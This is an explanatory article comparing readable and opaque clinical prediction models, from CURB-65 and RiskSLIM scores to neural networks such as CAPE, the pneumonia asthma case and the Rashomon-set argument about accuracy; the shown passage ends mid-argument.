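# White-box and black-box medical AI: transparency, accuracy and accountability

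## What makes a clinical algorithm a white box or a black box

A clinical algorithm is a set procedure that takes facts about a patient and returns something a clinician can use, such as a risk of death, an alert or a recommended treatment. Some fit on a pocket card, and others run as software inside a hospital's record system. Software that gives clinicians this kind of patient-specific output is called clinical decision support. In a white-box model, a trained person can read and follow every step from patient data to output. A model is a black box when nobody, or nobody outside the company that made it, can follow those steps, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

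Programmers began building medical AI in the 1960s by writing experts' knowledge as if-then rules, and a user could trace the steps from the rules to a conclusion. MYCIN, from the early 1970s, was the first major attempt to imitate a clinician's reasoning in this way. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes how such systems failed on sufficiently complex problems and how the field turned to machine learning, in which a computer works out a formula from the records of past patients. People do not write these formulas, and they cannot read the larger ones.

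### From a patient's data to a decision

Machine learning in medicine usually produces a prediction model, a formula that takes a patient's measurements and gives the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. The probability alone doesn't determine whether to act, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the risk at or above which the clinician acts.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, at or above which the surgeon performs an advanced operation instead of a more conservative one. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer, and so judging the benefit of operating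 on a cancer to be nine times the harm of operating needlessly. In general, a threshold *t* sets the ratio of harm to benefit at *t*/(1 − *t*). Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX from 5% (19 needless operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). This judgement is not part of the model, so a hospital can use a readable formula with a threshold that nobody has justified.

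An example with invented numbers shows how researchers evaluate such a model. The model gives each of 200 pneumonia patients one of three risks of dying within 30 days.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Died | Survived | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| 40% | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |

With the threshold at 10%, the model flags 100 patients, including 18 of the 20 who died, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) is 90%. The other 82 are false alarms, which make up 46% of the 180 survivors. Raising the threshold to 40% cuts the false alarms to 28 but lowers sensitivity to 60%, a trade-off that applies to every model, white-box or black-box.

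The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The table contains 3,600 such pairs, and if ties count as half, the AUC is 0.79; chance would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. It is exact in the first two rows and poor in the last, where the model predicted 40% and 30% died. A model can have a good AUC and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every woman's predicted risk would then be far below the threshold for advanced surgery. The warning is relevant because Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, tabulated recent models for diagnosing pneumonia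 and marked calibration as unreported for nearly all of them.

All of these measures need only a model's predictions and the actual outcomes, so anyone who has both can score a black-box model as easily as a white-box one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton therefore argued that when people ask for a model that is interpretable as well as accurate, they must want something that the scores do not capture.

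### A white box worked by hand

CURB-65 is a white box small enough to run in one's head. Hospital doctors use it for adults with community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection that began outside hospital, and Zhu and colleagues count it among the most widely used ways of predicting how such patients will fare. The name lists its five items: confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure and age 65. NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), the current guideline from the body that advises the health service in England, includes the score. Take an invented patient, a woman of 72:

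- Confusion: she knows where she is and scores 9 out of 10 on a short memory test. A point requires 8 or less, or new disorientation. No point.
- Urea: her blood level is 9.1 mmol/litre, over the limit of 7. One point.
- Respiratory rate: she takes 24 breaths a minute, and the cut-off is 30. No point.
- Blood pressure: hers is 118/58. The upper figure is well clear of the danger line of 90, but a lower figure of 60 or less earns the point by itself. One point.
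- Age: she is over 65. One point.

She scores 3. NICE classes scores of 3 to 5 as high risk, with a chance of death above 15%, and tells doctors to consider admitting these patients and, where appropriate, referring them to critical care. A score of 2 means a risk of 3% to 15%, and the options range from hospital-level care at home to a bed on a ward. A score of 0 or 1 means a risk below 3%, and the doctor can consider sending the patient home.

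Her admission depends on a blood pressure reading. If the lower figure had been 61, she would have scored 2. A doctor who sees this can take the reading again, or can discount the point because her pressure has always been low. The doctor can also see how crude the score is. A rate of 29 breaths a minute counts the same as a rate of 12, and new confusion adds one point, the same as being 65 or older. The score has no item for other illnesses. NICE tells doctors to use it together with their own judgement, because other conditions or pregnancy can affect it.

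### A risk from millions of weights

In *Chest radiograph-based artificial intelligence predictive model for mortality in community-acquired pneumonia*, Quah, Liew and colleagues used a neural network for the same task. Their model, CAPE, uses only one chest X-ray. Software first shrinks the image to 244 by 244 pixels, or about 60,000 brightness values. The network multiplies neighbouring values by numerical weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to another layer that does the same. Early layers in networks of this type respond to edges and textures, and deeper ones to patterns such as the shape of an abnormality in the lung. The final output is a mortality score from 0 to 100.

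The team started from Xception, an existing image-recognition network with more than 20 million weights in its standard form, and adapted it with 2,235 X-rays from a single hospital in Singapore. A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction reduces the error.

On 315 later admissions, 61 of which ended in death within 30 days, CAPE had an AUC of 0.79. In the same patients, CURB-65 reached 0.76 and the Pneumonia Severity Index, an older score with 20 variables, reached 0.80. With so few deaths the margins of error overlap, so the study does not establish that any of the three ranks patients better than the others. *AI predicts mortality risk in pneumonia patients* (Morton, 2023) reports that another network, from Seoul National University, did outperform CURB-65. At a threshold of 20%, CAPE flagged 47 of the 61 patients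 who died and 85 of the 254 who survived. Its calibration had looked ideal in the data used to build it, but in the new patients its predicted risks were too low on average and also too extreme. The team corrected this by refitting two numbers, which did not require understanding the model's 20 million parameters.

Suppose CAPE gives the 72-year-old woman a score of 42, and her doctor thinks this is too high. The doctor has no reading to retake, and could print out every weight in CAPE without finding one that represents her urea, her age or a shadow on her left lung.

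### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers on medical AI use these three words loosely and often interchangeably. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found several near-synonyms. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) concludes that none of the terms has a good definition. The differences still matter, because a developer can supply one of these things and withhold the others.

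Transparency is the availability of information about a system's workings, data, testing, purpose and use. Interpretability, a narrower term, is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself reaches its output. Explainability is the loosest of the three terms and usually means that a user can get an understandable account of why the model produced an output. The account may come from the model itself, if it is readable, or it may be a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after a black box has given its output. *NEWRON* (2021) repeats a distinction from a survey by Arrieta and colleagues, in which interpretability is a passive feature of a model and explainability covers the active steps that make its workings clear.

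CAPE's transparency, explainability and interpretability differ widely. The system is fairly transparent, because its developers published where the X-rays came from, how they trained the network and how it performed, including its calibration failure. Many writers would also call it explainable because it has a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the X-ray with most influence on the score, but its interpretability is close to nil.

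### Lipton's tests

How would one tell whether a person can follow a model? Lipton proposed three tests, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by them. (Lipton files all three under "transparency", though what they measure is interpretability in the sense just given.)

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. CURB-65 is simulatable because a person can work through it in under a minute. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than 230 days to use each of Xception's weights once, and the network uses most of them many times per image.

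*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. A decision tree branch that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard, unlike a pixel's brightness times 0.013. Readable parts let a doctor spot an odd one, such as a weight that marks asthma as protective in pneumonia, but they can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight for vaccination is easy to read in each version, but someone who takes it for the effect of the vaccine will be wrong in at least one of them.

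*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution. There is no such guarantee for a deep network. Quah and colleagues stopped training CAPE once its AUC on a test set had reached 0.89, and a second run might well have ended with different weights. Later authors have loosened this requirement. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) requires only that a user can understand the procedure by which the model produces its output. A program that finds the most similar past patient and copies that patient's diagnosis would therefore qualify.

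*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the tests so that any model a person can simulate also passes the other two. This seems too simple, because a network with six weights is easy to work through on paper, but its training comes with no more guarantees than that of a large network.

### Where opacity comes from

A model that fails these tests is opaque, or closed to inspection, but so is a simple model that is kept secret. Jenna Burrell, whose scheme Hildt applies to medicine, separated three sources of opacity: the complexity of the model, deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, and the reader's lack of the training needed to understand the model. The scheme is useful because each source has a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching readers or hiring an expert makes up for a lack of training. Neither reduces complexity, which calls for a simpler model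 or some substitute for reading the complex one.

The definition assumes a trained reader, so a model is not a black box merely because an untrained person cannot understand it. Training does, however, affect who benefits from a white-box model. CURB-65 is fully public, but a patient who does not know what urea is can understand little of it.

### Four hard cases

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum *s* into a risk with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A sum of −2 gives a risk of 12%. Suppose that a company sells hospitals a logistic regression with eight terms and keeps the weights secret. (Epic's sepsis model, a proprietary alert used in many US hospitals, is a real example with more terms.) The company's engineers can check any prediction with a calculator, but the doctor who receives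 the alert cannot. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) counts a function as a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated to comprehend. This is right for the doctor, but the company could make the model a white box by publishing its eight weights, and no such step exists for CAPE.

A published formula with 400 terms hides nothing, and each term may be plain, but no one can hold the whole formula in mind. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a very large linear model or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readability also depends on whether the reader wants to understand the whole model or one prediction. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, a doctor can follow one patient's path in a dozen steps without learning how the tree treats other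 patients. A 400-term formula is harder to follow even for one patient, because every term affects every prediction, although a computer can list the ten terms that contributed most. Such a formula falls somewhere between a white box and a black box. People who want a white box have to keep their models small on purpose, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does by limiting the depth of its decision trees.

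A network whose weights anyone may download is fairly transparent but hardly interpretable. RSNA News, from the Radiological Society of North America, has covered one such open-source network, which uses a chest X-ray to estimate the risk of death from respiratory disease. Publishing the weights removes the secrecy but not the complexity. Blackman and Veerapen note that the inner workings of even the most complex program can be described completely, but that the description would be too unwieldy for any human to understand. Open weights still let a hospital measure the network's sensitivity and calibration on its own past patients before relying on it, a test that a secretive owner can refuse to allow.

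The last case is a doctor who looks at a patient and says "I don't like the look of him". Lipton observes that human beings pass none of the three tests. The reasons doctors give for a judgement are post-hoc explanations, which may not match how they reached it. Blackman and Veerapen quote a writer who calls opaque decisions "commonplace in medicine". A defender of doctors can reply that they usually know which facts they weighed, even if they could not state the weights, and that a colleague can question them about a fact they left out. Doctors do differ from CAPE in this respect, but only in degree, and their intuition is still not a white box.

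Readability is probably best treated as a matter of degree for all of these models. It depends on the model's size, whether its parts mean anything, how much its owner has published and who is reading. The secret eight-term formula is a white box to the engineer and a black box to the doctor. Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but adds that human capacity is limited enough for the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude. People can disagree about whether the 20 variables of the Pneumonia Severity Index are too many to follow at a bedside, but 20 million would clearly be too many.

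## Models built to be read

Developers make a white-box model by limiting its form before training starts. They may allow only a handful of items with whole-number points, a short list of rules, or one curve per measurement, and then have a computer find the best model within those limits. These forms differ in what a doctor can check and in when they become hard to read.

### Points scores found by optimisation

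CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, works much like CURB-65. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. A panel of experts chose the items and the points.

Other developers fit a logistic regression to patient records and round its weights to whole numbers. Rounding is crude, because a weight of 0.4 becomes 0 and the item disappears, while 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, presented a method called RiskSLIM that searches among whole-number scores directly. It looks for the score with the lowest value of

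average loss + *C* × number of items used

The loss for one patient is the negative logarithm of the probability the score gave to the observed outcome. If the score gives a 90% risk and the event occurs, the loss is 0.11. If the event does not occur, the loss is 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, which pushes predicted risks towards observed rates. *C* is the penalty for each extra item, so an item stays only if it lowers the average loss by more than *C*.

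With 20 candidate items and points from −5 to 5, there are 11^20 possible scores, or nearly 700 billion billion, too many for any computer to try. RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss function with flat planes that touch it from below. These are quick to compute with and give a lower limit on the loss of any score in a given region. The algorithm splits the possible scores into regions and discards each region whose lower limit is higher than the loss of the best score found so far. Once it has ruled out any better score, it has proved that this score is the best one for the training data. That proof can take a long time. Ustun and Rudin obtained it for two of six public datasets, with five items and 20 minutes of computing per problem.

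If a score performs badly, the proof rules out a poor search as the reason. The developer can then relax a limit, such as a cap on the number of items or age cut-offs, and see how much performance improves. Searching directly also protects calibration. In 961 mammography records, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5.0 percentage points for RiskSLIM and between 8.5 and 16.2 for three ways of rounding. All four methods ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85.

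Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital and used RiskSLIM to build a score for seizures in intensive care, now known as 2HELPS2B. Most seizures there cause no convulsions, so staff need an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a meta-analysis of more than 20,000 critically ill adults with suspected seizures, in which continuous EEG found nonconvulsive seizures in about 16%. Continuous EEG is expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that giving it to some patients can leave others without it. A score based on a shorter initial recording can help staff decide whom to keep monitoring.

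According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, 2HELPS2B has six items: a history of seizures and five EEG patterns. RiskSLIM uses the total score directly in the logistic formula, so each point multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. With a constant of −3, for example, the risk is 5% for a patient with no points, 12% with one point, 27% with two and 50% with three.

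A neurologist can check every item in the 2HELPS2B score against the EEG trace and redo the sum. The score does not explain how to recognise a pattern in the trace, which takes training, and two neurologists who disagree about a pattern will get different totals. The points for each item are the numbers that a computer found to fit best, and are not based on a medical argument. The score's table gives only the risk of seizures. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* tests the score against recovery of consciousness and death in hospital, but a doctor cannot read the probability of either from that table.

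### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that fits the patient decides the answer. An invented list for pneumonia might run:

1. If the patient is newly confused and the lower blood pressure figure is 60 or less, the risk is high.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 80 or older and urea is above 7, the risk is high.
3. Otherwise, if the patient takes 30 or more breaths a minute, the risk is high.
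4. Otherwise, the risk is low.

The 72-year-old woman whom CURB-65 placed in the high-risk group is low risk on this rule list, and her doctor can see why: she is not confused, is under 80 and takes 24 breaths a minute. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CORELS that, like RiskSLIM, can prove that no other list within the set limits fits the training data better. A decision tree works like a rule list, except that both answers to a question can lead to further questions.

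The order of the rules affects their meaning. Rule 3 covers only patients to whom rules 1 and 2 do not apply, so the death rate among the patients it flags is not the death rate of everyone who breathes that fast. Deleting rule 1 also changes which patients reach rules 2 and 3. An item in a points score, by contrast, adds the same amount wherever it appears in the list.

Length is the other difficulty. A decision tree that is three yes-or-no questions deep has up to eight end points, and one that is ten deep has up to 1,024. Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box AI*, describe PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that added comments to laboratory reports and had about 950 rules. The pathologists who used it maintained it themselves, adding rules one by one. Their experience suggests that experts can maintain a rule base too long for anyone to remember in full, as long as they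 can find the rule behind a particular comment.

A readable list can also be useless. Xu and colleagues trained CORELS to recognise depression from blood chemistry, using 1,000 records from UK Biobank, a large British research database. When one group outnumbered the other by five to one or more, CORELS classed every test patient as free of depression.

### Additive models

Rules and points usually cut a measurement at a threshold, which suits a risk that rises gradually rather badly. A generalised additive model has a curve for each measurement and adds up their heights. If it also has terms for pairs of measurements, the formula is

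g(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which here is the risk of death. The function g turns that risk into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. Log-odds can take any value, so adding them never produces a risk below 0% or above 100%. The constant *b*₀ sets the starting level. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve that gives the amount to add for the patient's value of one measurement. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of measurements, and a developer can print it as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

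For the same 72-year-old woman, invented curves might give these amounts:

| Term | Her value | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.20 |
| Age | 72 | +0.10 |
| Urea | 9.1 mmol/litre | +0.25 |
| Breaths per minute | 24 | −0.10 |
| Lower blood pressure figure | 58 | +0.30 |
| Confusion | none | −0.15 |
| Age and urea together | 72 and 9.1 | +0.10 |
| Total | | −1.70 |

Her risk is 1/(1 + e^1.70), or 15.4%, compared with 10% for the constant alone. Blood pressure contributes most. If her diastolic pressure had been 61 and the curve's value there had been +0.27, her risk would have been 15.1%, but in CURB-65 the same small difference moved her out of the high-risk group.

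Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied such models to hospital data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their program builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only one measurement. It then ranks all pairs of measurements by how much they would reduce the remaining error and adds the best few. It repeats the training on random resamples of the patients and uses the spread of the results to calculate each curve's error bars. Open-source software now offers models of this type as "explainable boosting machines".

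The program shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A doctor who distrusts a curve can therefore delete it without raising or lowering everyone's predicted risk. The doctor can also redraw the curve by hand.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s study recounted by Caruana and colleagues. Researchers from several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They hoped to test a model in a clinical trial. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset and a lead of about 0.02 on another. But the team judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

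The reason was a rule learned by another program the researchers had tried. Its if-then rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them. According to this one, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

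As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of asthmatic pneumonia patients would die if they stayed at home, that 5% die after intensive care, and that 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records contain only the 5%, because hospitals did not send asthmatic patients home. A program trained on these records correctly finds that asthma goes with fewer deaths. If a hospital used its predictions to decide whom to admit, it would send asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care, and the asthma pattern would make the predictions more accurate.

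The team assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too. It could have corrected the asthma problem, for instance by removing that variable or by training without asthmatic patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive care, and a network might then have linked pregnancy to lower risk without anyone noticing. The logistic regression had the asthma error as well, but a person could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

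Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets two decades later. It covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and included 46 items of information on each patient. Their additive model had 56 terms and was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried on this dataset. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and they could correct the model by deleting or redrawing that term.

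They also found patterns they had not been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and the team suspected the same cause, earlier or more intensive treatment. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The records listed normal or unmeasured rates as 0, the value for 91% of patients. The curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might be real or an accident of the data.

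### What the asthma case proves

The case shows that a model can perform well on held-out patients and still be dangerous for the decision it is meant to support. It also shows that someone with medical knowledge can find such a fault by reading the model, before it harms anyone. This is a strong argument for readable models wherever past treatment has shaped the records, as it has in nearly all hospital data.

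The asthma case is weaker evidence against neural networks than many retellings suggest. The team inferred that the networks contained the asthma pattern because the rules did, not from looking inside the networks. The networks were never used to turn asthmatic patients away. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, report that Caruana and colleagues demonstrated the error in a black-box model, but the model Caruana and colleagues used to show it in 2015 was the readable one. The error came from the data and the question being asked. Any accurate model of who died under the usual care would have contained it, and readability made it visible but did not prevent it.

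The case also does not show that readers will catch every error of this type. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew it was wrong. The 1990s study had readable models too, but its researchers did not recognise the similar problems with lung disease and chest pain. A false pattern that sounds plausible would be even harder to notice.

Anyone who redraws the asthma curve has to guess its height, because the records contain little information about what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. Deleting the curve treats asthma as irrelevant, which is also wrong. Part of the pattern may also remain in related items, since the dataset has a separate entry for wheezing. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting the curves as causal, because some would change shape if a developer added or removed items and retrained the model, like the weight for vaccination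 in Lipton's example.

The same team also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could examine all the curves, so the researchers listed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were counts of hospital stays over different periods, so they largely repeated one fact. The six terms together added about 1.5 to the log-odds, less than a third of the roughly 5 needed to get from the average risk of 9% to 93%, so a doctor who read only the list would have missed most of the calculation. The researchers acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction.

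Grouping the terms is one way to shorten the list. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) describes models for cancer genetics that sort genes into pathways, which are sets of genes that work together, and give each pathway one weight. Training sets most of the weights to zero. A biologist can then see which pathways the prediction depends on, but can't easily see how the activity of a single gene changes it.

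### Image models with readable parts

All these models take named measurements as input, whereas an X-ray is a grid of brightness values. Developers have therefore tried to put a readable stage inside a neural network and leave the rest unchanged.

In a prototype network, that stage compares parts of the new image with stored examples, on the principle of "this looks like that". Bektaş and Gönen think that this suits doctors, who often recall typical past cases when they make a judgement. Take an invented network for mammograms that stores three patches from earlier patients: two masses with spiky edges, which suggest cancer, and one with a smooth edge, which suggests a harmless lump. The calculation runs as follows:

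1. The network turns each region of the new mammogram into a list of numbers.
2. It measures how close each list is to the list for each stored patch, and keeps the best match. Say the similarities are 0.9 and 0.4 for the spiky patches and 0.1 for the smooth one.
3. It multiplies the similarities by fixed weights, here 2, 2 and −2, and adds them up, which gives 2.4.
4. It adds a constant of −1.5 and converts the result of 0.9 into a risk of 71%.

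A radiologist can look at the stored patches, see which part of the new image matched them and redo the sum. Bektaş and Gönen recommend prototypes that come from real patients, so that the doctor can also open the earlier patient's record. Step 2 is the weak point because the numbers behind the similarity are not labelled. Two patches may match because both edges are spiky or because both images came from the same scanner. The screen shows the same pair of pictures in either case, so the radiologist has to infer the reason for the match. Developers can have experts outline the relevant region in training images, then penalise the network for matches outside it. This keeps the network to the right part of the image but does not reveal which property of that part produced the match.

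A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of the examples used by a prototype network. The first stage estimates concepts such as "irregular edge" or "calcium deposits" from the image, and the second calculates the risk from those estimates alone. If the second stage is a short formula, a radiologist can follow it. A radiologist who disagrees with an estimate can also correct it and see how the risk changes, which is impossible with an ordinary network.

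Information that the concept names don't describe can still leak into the prediction. The first stage usually produces a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the decimals can carry this extra information. Suppose that two masses score 0.93 and 0.97 for "irregular edge". A radiologist would read both as a yes. If the formula gives this concept a weight of 20, the difference of 0.04 adds 0.8 to the log-odds and more than doubles the odds of cancer. When developers train both stages together to predict cancer, the training rewards any use of the decimals that improves the prediction. The decimals may then encode breast density, the type of scanner or something else that is not on the list, in which case the formula is still easy to read but its labels are wrong.

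Developers can prevent this leakage by rounding every concept to yes or no and training the second stage on radiologists' labels. The model then loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, because a useful sign that isn't on the list can no longer affect the result. Even without leakage, only the second stage is a white box. How the network gets from pixels to "irregular edge" is still as hard to follow as in CAPE, so a radiologist has to check each concept against the image.

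### Rules written by a language model

Since 2025 researchers have also used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write rules that people can read. Medical Heuristic Learning, the method of Xu and colleagues, produces a short program in the Python programming language:

1. Ordinary statistical software summarises each measurement and its link with the outcome in the training data.
2. A language model writes a table of medical background, with a suggested threshold for each measurement.
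3. From both, the language model drafts a set of rules as code, with a comment on the medical reason for each branch.
4. The software runs the rules on the training patients and returns a sample of the errors, including patients whom the previous version had classified correctly.
5. The language model makes a small edit, such as changing one or two thresholds, and the last two steps repeat.
6. The software keeps every working version and selects the one that does best on a separate set of patients.

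After that the code is frozen. The language model plays no part in predictions, and the same patient data always give the same answer. In one run on intensive-care records, the first draft caught about 95% of the true cases but correctly ruled out only 15% of patients without the condition. The software selected the version from the ninth revision, which was better balanced.

The approach has an advantage when data are scarce, probably because the language model supplies thresholds that cannot be learned from a few patients. With ten training patients from the intensive-care database, the rules had an F1 score of 0.685, compared with 0.520 for CORELS. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are true cases. The results for depression in UK Biobank were poor. Half of the test patients were cases, so flagging every patient would have scored 0.667, but the rules scored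 between 0.59 and 0.62. The rules were readable, but they were right about 53% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance.

The choice of language model also affects which patients the rules flag. On the depression data, rules written by GPT-5.5 caught 90% of cases and cleared 19% of the other patients, while rules written by Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 72% and cleared 50%. These rules return only yes or no, so the code fixes the balance between missed cases and false alarms. A doctor cannot adjust that balance by choosing a different risk threshold, as they could with 2HELPS2B or an additive model.

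Anyone who knows some Python can trace a patient through the rules and compare each threshold with the medical literature. The comments need more caution, because a language model writes them to explain why each line is there, and it can give a convincing reason for a wrong threshold. The automatic checks look for problems such as syntax errors and undefined names, but they do not establish that a medical reason is correct. Xu and colleagues expect rules to become hard to read when there are very many measurements or complicated interactions between them.

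Frozen code makes revisions easy to inspect. Xu and colleagues simulated a hospital that stops recording one set of signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and starts recording another. The language model revised the old rules using data from 40 new patients. Compared with rules written from scratch using the same data, the revised rules caught more sepsis cases (89% against 81%) but correctly cleared fewer patients without sepsis (29% against 37%), so overall accuracy was nearly the same. A reviewer could compare the old and new code line by line and decide whether to accept that trade-off.

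Other designs still use the language model during care. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical system for dementia clinics in which a fixed rule checks two blood markers, a memory test and a brain scan, and reports probable Alzheimer's disease if all the results meet its criteria. A language model then drafts a plan for further tests and treatment. The rule works the same way for every patient, so the clinician needs to read it only once, but has to check every plan.

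## Whether readable models predict less well

Many researchers assume that a model people can read will predict less accurately than one they can't read. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later published a graph of the supposed trade-off when it invited proposals for research on explainable AI. If the assumption is right, a hospital that insists on a white-box model will miss some patients whom a black box would have identified.

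Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who developed RiskSLIM with Berk Ustun, called the trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her claim covers only structured data, that is, tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or urea. She argued that when such data are well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often perform no better than much simpler models such as logistic regression. She also pointed out that DARPA's graph had no units on its axes and was not based on any data.

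Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried performed within 1% of each other. But the team could show a logistic regression to the power engineers, whose comments exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly. Medical records have similar faults. Caruana and colleagues, for example, found heart rates recorded as 0 in their pneumonia data by reading one of their model's curves.

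### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from something Breiman himself noticed, that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as good as the best one:

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* }

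*F* is every model of a given kind, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, and *θ* is a tolerance the analyst chooses. If *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of *F* that belongs to the set.

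The larger the set of good models, the better the chance that it includes a simple one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) calculated this chance for an artificial case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models give a 99% chance that at least one is good. If 0.1% are good, the same chance requires 5,156 simple models.

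The three researchers concede that real simple models are not drawn at random. Their more general argument is geometric. A small change to a good model usually gives another good model, so good models form clusters. For example, a complex model might have a curve for age with a dozen small wiggles. Smoothing out the wiggles hardly changes the error, so the smoothed model belongs to the same cluster. If the clusters are wide and every complex model has simple models close to it, at least one cluster will contain a simple model.

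Medical data tend to have large Rashomon sets because outcomes are noisy, so two patients with identical measurements can fare differently. Suppose the best model, A, is wrong for 10% of patients and model B for 13%. If the set includes only models within two percentage points of the best, B is outside it. Now suppose that chance reverses the outcome for 20% of patients. Model A's error becomes 90% × 20% + 10% × 80%, or 26%, and model B's becomes 27.8%. The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.8, so B is now in the set. The noise also makes the models harder to tell apart in a test. With 100 patients, it raises the standard error of A's measured error rate from 3.0 points to 4.4.

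Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, traced how this leads to simpler models in practice:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of patients to the next.
2. Complex models therefore fit the accidents of the training sample and do worse on new patients.
3. An analyst who checks for this sees the drop and switches to a simpler kind of model.
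4. Among simpler models, a larger share is close to the best, so an even simpler one may do as well.

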